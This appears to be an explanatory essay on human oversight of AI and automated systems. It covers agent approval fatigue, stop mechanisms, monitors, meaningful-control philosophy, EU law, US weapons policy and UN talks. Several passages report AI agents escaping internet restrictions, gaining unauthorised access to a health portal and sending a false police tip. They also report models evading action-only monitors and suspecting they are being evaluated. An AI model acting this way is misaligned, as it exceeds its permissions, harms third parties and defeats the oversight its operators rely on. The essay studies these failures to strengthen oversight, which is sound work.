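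Suppose a programmer runs five agents, each of which works for 4 minutes and then asks for a permission that takes the programmer 1 minute to check. The programmer receives 60 requests an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour day, and checking them leaves no time for anything else. Most people in this position will check faster, approve everything or turn the requests off.

Permission requests also work only if the agent makes them. OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026 partly because the model would go ahead with tasks without asking the user, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The requests would be more reliable if something outside the agent enforced them, such as a payment service that won't send money until a person confirms.

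### Detecting, deciding and stopping

Even an operator with only one machine has to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the machine before the harm is done. OpenAI made the last step fast in November 2026, when it introduced Control Room, a central service that research jobs need permission from whenever they use a model. Once a person or a monitoring program orders a job to stop, the model can keep producing output for it for at most 35 seconds, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The stop works even if the job's own code doesn't respond to the order.

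Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than stopping the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. With Control Room, a prompt order would have ended the job within about 19 minutes of the breach, but the 35-second limit would have made little difference if the reviewers had been just as unsure what to do.

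Other incidents went unnoticed for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It took two months to detect and report the false tip, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

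Two months is about 150,000 times as long as 35 seconds, but the figures measure different things, so they don't show that one company is quicker than the other. Even so, the next improvement should probably come from ordering stops sooner. Cutting the stopping time from 35 seconds to zero would have changed nothing in Australia or Philadelphia, because nobody had given an order to stop. A stop also can't undo what a machine has already done, such as sending a tip.

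### Alternatives to approving every action

The most obvious way to save attention is to require approval only for high-stakes actions. If 24 of the programmer's 480 daily requests involve large payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, the programmer could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in two hours. The Cipher Brief's article similarly recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. But small actions can add up. If the other 456 requests each spend $20, the agents spend $9,120 without approval, so the system also needs a limit on total spending.

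People can also check a random sample of actions afterwards. If the programmer checks 24 of each day's 480 actions, a fault that affects one action in ten has a 92 percent chance of turning up on the first day, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 2 percent chance. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults in work that someone can still correct, but it gives little protection against a rare disaster.

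Choosing carefully which cases to review can reduce the load further. Suppose people would have to review 40 percent of cases to reach a target reliability if they picked them at random, but only 30 percent if software picked the ones most likely to be wrong. With 1,000 cases a day and five minutes per review, the software would save just over eight hours of work a day, but 25 hours of reviewing would remain.

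Limits set in advance need no attention while the machine is running, and they work at any speed. Examples include map boundaries, spending caps, California's freeway ban, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. But someone has to foresee what the limits must block. OpenAI's agent escaped in September through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the designers had not restricted tightly enough. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its sandboxes. This should find more gaps than people would find alone, though any that the models miss may remain open.

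Unlike people, machine monitors can read everything an agent does. Wang and colleagues judged that independent reviewers who read the evidence the agents had ignored were among the controls that could have addressed most of the failures they studied, but nobody tested such reviewers. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In the others, it often would not have been enough because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again.

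Monitors also make mistakes. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found earlier cases like the September one that its monitor had not rated seriously enough. Sometimes the monitor had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent hadn't reached the outside service at all. False alarms are also a problem, because they again take up people's attention. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, people have 1,000 false alarms to examine each day.

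A monitor that can stop the machine by itself avoids that queue, but this works only where stopping is safe. According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. The worst result is probably some lost research time. A car that stops to wait for permission at a junction where the traffic lights are out blocks the road, possibly for an ambulance. Waymo's cars can pull over by themselves when they lose contact with their remote assistants. If they had also done so when an answer was slow to arrive, some of San Francisco's junctions might have stayed clear.

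## What makes human control meaningful

Human control is meaningful when the person's understanding and reasons shape the outcome. A person can have a working stop button and still have little influence over what a machine does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons, and researchers in several fields have since tried to work out what it requires.

### A phrase from the campaign against autonomous weapons

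In March 2013, a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence had written that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires on them by itself, and that this could be legal. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out the tension in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

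Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The people responsible for an attack must have information about the area, the reason the system suggested the target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The group added that someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so setting parameters can't be enough for meaningful control. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reports that a minister reassured Parliament that June that a person was always involved in setting the parameters of defensive weapons in automatic mode. Article 36 (2015) later ruled out another weak form of control, in which a person presses a button because a computer prompts them to.

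The phrase "meaningful human control" soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over some of its functions, or over each attack. A crew that can switch off its ship's anti-missile gun controls the system, but it doesn't control each attack if the gun fires at six missiles in a minute without anyone's approval.

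### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its general definition of such control on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

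Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines together. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if either were different. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless the tests vary the circumstances. Uber's car had a long record on the Tempe route, but its software couldn't properly represent one reason to brake, a woman crossing away from a crosswalk.

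The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. This person doesn't have to be in control when an accident happens. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer properly but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink before driving.

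A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when its operator has little to do, provided the system responds to the reasons of designers or lawmakers and someone can answer for it. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a car that can't cope with cyclists could drive in a separate lane without them.

Control of this kind doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't recognise civilians to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their definition also doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant. Two people who disagree about whether a car should break the speed limit to get its passenger to hospital will also disagree about whether the car meets the tracking condition. The definition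 is still useful because it requires a designer to state whose reasons the machine is supposed to follow.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the overseer. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer needs four things to do this.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure |
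|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does, or its effects | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on objections |
| Access to knowledge | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The display doesn't show what state the system is in |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders |
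| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A racist admissions officer overrules high rankings of people of colour |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for how they oversee a system. Good oversight also requires fitting intentions. A racist admissions officer, for example, can be fully responsible in this sense and still make the outcome worse.

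Ordinary working conditions can also distort an overseer's intentions. A manager who has to hire the strongest candidates may not want to correct an unfair ranking if that means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful decision pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, though designers can't stop someone who means harm.

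Gaube, Langer and colleagues turned these conditions into practical questions in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), written after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, as well as enough time and resources.

Their framework also spreads oversight across several people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI system's report on one patient. A developer examines weeks of results, finds that the system is getting worse and retrains it. A compliance officer can order the retraining if the developer doesn't do it. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on four kinds of work, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem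 to the other. The framework can help people find weaknesses in theory, but this doesn't yet show that it prevents harm.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is right when errors are common enough to count. But a company can't wait to measure how well oversight prevents a disaster that might happen once in 20 years, so it has to check whether the overseer has the necessary power, knowledge, self-control and intentions.

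### The operator who approves everything

A programmer who supervises five agents and approves all 480 of their daily requests has causal power, because the agents would stop if she refused. But if she could read the requests and would rather do something else, her intentions don't fit the job. If no normal person could stay attentive through 480 requests, she lacks self-control, and on Sterz and colleagues' account she isn't responsible for the errors she misses. Her employer may be responsible, because it created those conditions.

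Employers can easily overlook this. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules for oversight list what people must be able to do, but include little about whether they can realistically do it at every decision. If the programmer approves even the errors that a manager plants to test her, the agents would behave the same way without her. Her approvals then add nothing to human control, though the agents might still be under meaningful human control because of spending limits or other restrictions that someone set and understands.

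### Four seconds to object

Sterz and colleagues say that having only a few seconds to respond to a warning can deprive a person of knowledge, and having only a split second can deprive them of causal power. But they also count a worker as an effective overseer if the worker hits a stop button just before a factory robot would injure someone. The worker needs almost no time because it is already clear what to do.

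So whether four seconds is enough depends on how much of the judgement the person has already made. It would probably have been enough for an attentive driver at Tempe, but it is far too short for someone who has to find out what they are looking at. Suppose an air-defence system is about to fire at an object that appears as a dot on a screen. Its operator needs two seconds to read the alert, 20 seconds to check the dot against flight plans and one second to press "stop". In four seconds, the operator can read the alert and press "stop" but can't check the dot, so they can't tell which shots to veto.

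A designer can test whether operators have enough time to use their veto by giving them the same cases with and without the time limit. If they stop 45 of 50 wrong decisions with unlimited time but only 12 when they have four seconds, their veto protects people in about a quarter of those cases. The designer could also make the system hold fire when nobody answers. That would protect an airliner but could let a missile through, so it makes sense only if wrongly holding fire would do less harm than wrongly firing.

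### Limits set months before

Some scholars, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, doubt that present autonomous weapons can make the distinctions the law requires. Asaro also thinks an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's procedures for planning attacks, even if nobody intervenes once the weapon is active. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone to act close to the attack, but they doubt commanders understand these weapons well enough for existing procedures to be enough.

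The system also has to operate in conditions its designer considered. Suppose an engineer sets a ship's gun to fire at anything that comes within 5 kilometres at more than 900 km/h. In a war zone far out at sea, nearly everything that does this is a missile. Six months later, the ship passes an airfield where friendly jets are training. The gun works as before, but it no longer responds to the commander's reasons, which are to shoot down missiles and spare friendly pilots.

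Van den Hoven has argued that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check too difficult. Old limits can therefore provide meaningful control if someone with authority confirms that they suit the place and period of use. An expiry date on the settings would help, because once it passed, the gun would stop firing automatically until an officer had reviewed them. The engineer who wrote the settings may be part of this control but isn't overseeing the gun, since oversight in Sterz and colleagues' sense means supervising the system.

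### A machine that overrules its pilot

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system can take control from the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back. This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

An unconscious pilot has no self-control and can't oversee anything, but the system still acts on the pilot's earlier wish to stay alive. The engineers who understand the system and the air force that chose to install it can answer for what it does. The system therefore meets both the tracking and tracing conditions, although it gives the pilot less direct control than they would have in an aircraft without it.

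In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) ask when a machine should take over from an impaired human. They suggest it should do so when a train driver lets the train reach an unsafe speed or a co-pilot is trying to crash an airliner. They also quote Gill Pratt of Toyota, who wanted cars to have an "autonomous guardian angel" that leaves drivers in control except when it can help them avoid danger or a bad decision.

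In the airliner, the machine would act against what the co-pilot wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition allows this, because the reasons that matter are those of the passengers, the airline and the law. In practice, though, the machine might misjudge a healthy pilot. Suppose one flight in 50 million has a pilot who is trying to crash, and a system that monitors pilots' behaviour always detects this. Suppose it also locks out a healthy crew by mistake on one flight in a million. It would prevent one crash for every 50 mistaken lockouts. If more than one in 50 of those lockouts led to a crash, the system would cause more crashes than it prevented.

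Ground-collision avoidance largely escapes this problem because it responds to the aircraft's path and doesn't have to diagnose whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or malicious. It also waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up, and a needless pull-up lasts only seconds. These features are a good model for machines that take control from people. However, the F-16's pilot can override the system, which protects against its errors but would let an airliner's co-pilot crash on purpose.

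The machine must also have correct information. The designers of Boeing's 737 Max software wanted to keep the aircraft safe, but the software was responding to a faulty sensor.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much an operator contributes to what a system does. They start from the entropy, or uncertainty, of the final action, and calculate the share that remains once the machine's output is known. In the simplest case, the formula is

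responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the action taken. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. A score of 0 means the recommendation fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the recommendation.

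Suppose a machine recommends "fire" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half. The uncertainty about the action is then one bit. If the operator always follows the recommendation, no uncertainty remains once we know it, so the score is 0. If the operator departs from it at random in 10 percent of cases, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The actions are still evenly split between firing and holding, so the score is 0.47/1 = 0.47. A little random disobedience therefore makes the operator appear responsible for almost half of what happens.

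The table shows what this score misses, assuming the machine is right in 90 percent of cases and errs equally often in both directions.

| Operator | Score | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 90 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10 |
| Departs at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 | 82 |
| Departs only when the machine is wrong | 0.47 | 100 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50 |

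The measure gives the same score to an operator who corrects every error and one who dissents at random, and a higher score to one who decides by tossing a coin. An operator who reverses every recommendation scores 0, despite changing every action. The measure also undervalues rare interventions. An operator who departs from the machine's recommendation in one case in 1,000 scores about 0.01, even if each intervention prevents many deaths.

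Douer and Meyer intended their measure to test claims that a human is in charge, on the premise that meaningful control requires at least some causal influence. They didn't intend it to measure good judgement. Their main example was a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has a separate source of information and the final say. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, knew how good the machine was and valued the outcomes as its designers did.

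The operator's score fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. The operator could always overrule the machine but rarely had a good reason to. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

This result is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a formal veto. But making a high score the goal would be a mistake, because operators could reach it by ignoring a machine that performs better than they do. The model also leaves out time, so an operator who must approve each shot can get the same score as one who has four seconds to stop it. And it measures only the operator's influence, so the influence of the engineer who set the gun's limits counts as the machine's, even though that engineer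 may have determined every shot it fires.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain how a gap can arise without anyone intending harm. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. If the weapon kills civilians, nobody had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that might have prevented the deaths.

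One reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to rely on something unpredictable. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, and a general who knowingly sends out an unreliable weapon is likewise responsible for what it does. This reply is persuasive when the general knew about the risk, but not when the supplier had described the weapon as reliable. In that case, it may apply to the supplier instead.

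The law can also make a company pay for damage even if no one is proven morally at fault. That helps the victims, but it doesn't give anyone the understanding needed to prevent another accident.

The opposite problem is that someone with little control gets the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator of a failed system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the company that built it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish's work in warning that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. Both problems can occur in the same accident, because the person nearest the controls is the easiest to blame when nobody is clearly responsible.

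Rafaela Vasquez, the only person convicted over the Tempe crash, fits this description in part. Uber had made her job harder, but she could have braked if she had been watching the road. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and a company can both be responsible for the same risk, so we could blame Uber more without blaming Vasquez any less.

To reduce the danger of scapegoating operators, a company could write down in advance, for each failure it can foresee, what the operator would see, what they could do and how long they would have. If no realistic action would prevent the harm, the company should change the system or itself accept responsibility for that failure.

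Calling someone an overseer without giving them real choices may also weaken their sense of responsibility. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. These feelings matter for preventing accidents, though they don't determine who is responsible. Douer and Meyer suggest that operators who contribute little may lose motivation, or interfere too much in order to feel involved.

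### When the overseer can't see what the machine is doing

The knowledge condition is especially hard to meet with the most advanced AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

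According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, so the remaining text is less reliable. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

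An overseer with the power to stop a model still needs to know when to use it. Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 jobs and 20 go seriously wrong. Suppose also that a monitor that can read the model's honest reasoning as well as its actions catches 18 of them, while one that sees only actions catches 12. Without access to the reasoning, the number of serious cases that nobody stops rises from two to eight, however quickly people respond to alerts.

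Sterz and colleagues would reply that an overseer needs sufficient knowledge, not perfect knowledge. A person can control an agent without following its reasoning if the agent works inside a sandbox the person understands. This works as long as the sandbox contains the agent, but designers decide how strict to make it partly by testing the model. The institute found that in 96 percent of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, designers may set its limits too loosely for real work.

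The tracing condition requires only one person who can understand what a system is capable of and what it might do. If even a model's developers lost that understanding, nobody would meet the condition. Like the person who tosses a coin, the company could still be answerable for a system that no one meaningfully controlled, because it knowingly released one it couldn't understand. The institute's findings don't show that developers have lost that understanding, but they are a good reason to make an agent's permissions depend on how well people can still monitor it.

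## What laws and military rules require of the human

The European Union's AI Act legally requires several of the conditions for meaningful control in "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. They don't fall on the overseer personally, although other laws might hold an overseer liable.

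### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under Article 14 of the Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must also enable overseers to do five things. For a recruiter who oversees software that ranks applicants, they might look like this:

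| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the software handles foreign qualifications badly, and can see that nobody in this month's top 50 has one |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without reading the applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 means the applicant outranked 80 percent of the others, not that they have an 80 percent chance of doing well |
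| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview the applicant ranked 212th |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | The recruiter can halt automatic rejections before the emails go out |

The list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by knowledge and causal power, but less of what they mean by self-control. It requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and the drivers in Volvo's experiment showed that awareness may not be enough. Article 14 also sets no maximum caseload, no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" until someone has measured it, but the text leaves this open.

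The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras that compare faces in a station with a watch list. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second officer who tends to copy the first adds much less protection. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

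The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. But the deployer can organise its own resources, so it largely decides how many cases each overseer gets. If an employer trained the recruiter well but gave her 2,000 rankings a day, a regulator would have to argue that she lacked the "necessary support".

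None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. The EU therefore adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The oversight rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Factory robots will mostly come under separate machinery rules, because the amendment exempted machinery from direct application of the Act (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

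Cooley notes that if a company lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without the new duties as long as the design stays materially the same. This gives a company that sells hiring software in November 2027 a reason not to redesign it, even if the changes would help recruiters notice its mistakes.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the EU data-protection law known as the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person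 obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way out, since a bank could simply have a clerk sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that Schufa was itself making automated decisions if lenders drew "strongly" on its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

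The court was right to look at the person's effect on outcomes, but a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the person did nothing. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its clerks may have signed every refusal unread, or they may have examined each application and found good reasons to refuse. The bank could find out which by planting some applications with wrong scores.

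The UK's version of the GDPR similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). Signing without reading presumably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but the definition doesn't specify how much reading would be enough.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objected to a European Commission proposal that would have replaced the article's prohibition with a conditional permission. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop this change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

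### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments let agencies use algorithms for important decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. People mostly can't do what the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations don't reliably help.
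3. The condition therefore gives little protection against a flawed algorithm.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that would otherwise be hard to defend, and front-line staff take the blame for errors.
5. Oversight policies therefore legitimise flawed systems.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that would wrongly cut off 100 of every 10,000 claimants, and legislators will accept no more than 20. The agency promises that caseworkers will catch 90 of the 100 mistakes, so the legislators approve software they would otherwise have rejected. If the caseworkers catch only 40, then 60 of every 10,000 claimants wrongly lose their benefits.

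For the second premise, Green has to show only that overseers catch far fewer errors than lawmakers assume, and the evidence on attention and automation bias makes that plausible. A claim that overseers are useless would be too strong, because people in many experiments caught a substantial share of errors. The fourth premise is harder to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the promise. The old system's errors matter too, because if caseworkers without software wrongly cut off 80 people, the software is an improvement even with weak oversight.

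Green proposes institutional review before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight, and then get democratic approval. A trial at the benefits agency would have shown that caseworkers catch 40 mistakes, not 90. This is a good requirement, but no review can foresee every failure, so someone must still be able to stop the software once it is in use.

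A regulator could also require proof that overseers are competent once the software is in use. Article 26 already requires competent overseers, and planting errors in the software's output could test whether they catch mistakes without overturning too many sound decisions. Such tests would answer much of Green's objection, provided that agencies had to change or withdraw a system whose overseers failed.

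Another reply is that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Article 14 supports this reading because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Suppose better data and testing prevent 70 of the agency's 100 mistakes, and caseworkers catch 40 percent of the remaining 30. Then 18 people wrongly lose their benefits, which is within the legislators' limit. But the mistakes that remain after testing may be harder to spot. If caseworkers catch only 25 percent of them, about 22 people wrongly lose their benefits, which exceeds the limit. The agency therefore has to test its caseworkers on the kinds of mistakes that get past the other safeguards.

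### Directive 3000.09

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cipher Brief still cited the 2023 version in 2026.

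The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials have told other governments that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so it permits weapons with no human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to launch a weapon, knowing how it behaves and what is likely to be in the area.

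It does require developers to test weapons realistically, make the controls easy for trained operators to understand, and provide clear procedures for switching weapons on and off. The armed services must supply training and doctrine. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the military fields them. This resembles Green's institutional review, except that the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and the public has no vote. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

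### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may want tighter limits than the military does. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

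The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expl ​ains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But in August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

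Commanders and elected officials answer for military operations, so they reasonably don't want to depend on a supplier that could restrict a tool they rely on. The developer's wish for some control is also reasonable, because it may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. The military ought to want technical warnings, such as that a model can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Whether to use a model that can reliably tell them apart is a political decision, so the company has a weaker claim to a veto over it, although it can still decline to sell.

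### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At its 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and other countries blocked binding limits, and the US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

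The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, made slightly more progress. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to conclude a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026.

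Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, so the consensus rule greatly affected the result.

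The parties also disagree about what the human must do. Suppose a commander launches a drone that spends two hours searching a 10-kilometre square for enemy radars and attacks any it finds without further human approval.

| Position | Backed by | The radar-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Article 36 | Not allowed unless a person approves each attack |
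| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Allowed if it has passed review and the commander has good grounds to expect lawful targets in the square |
| A ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest | International Committee of the Red Cross | Allowed within limits, if its behaviour is predictable |

If a radar were on a hospital roof, someone approving each attack could see the hospital before the drone fired. Under the US wording, the hospital's safety would instead depend on what the commander knew at launch and on any limits built into the drone. Negotiators' drafts from 2024 and 2025 combined the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording might attract more signatures, but governments could still disagree about whether to allow this drone.

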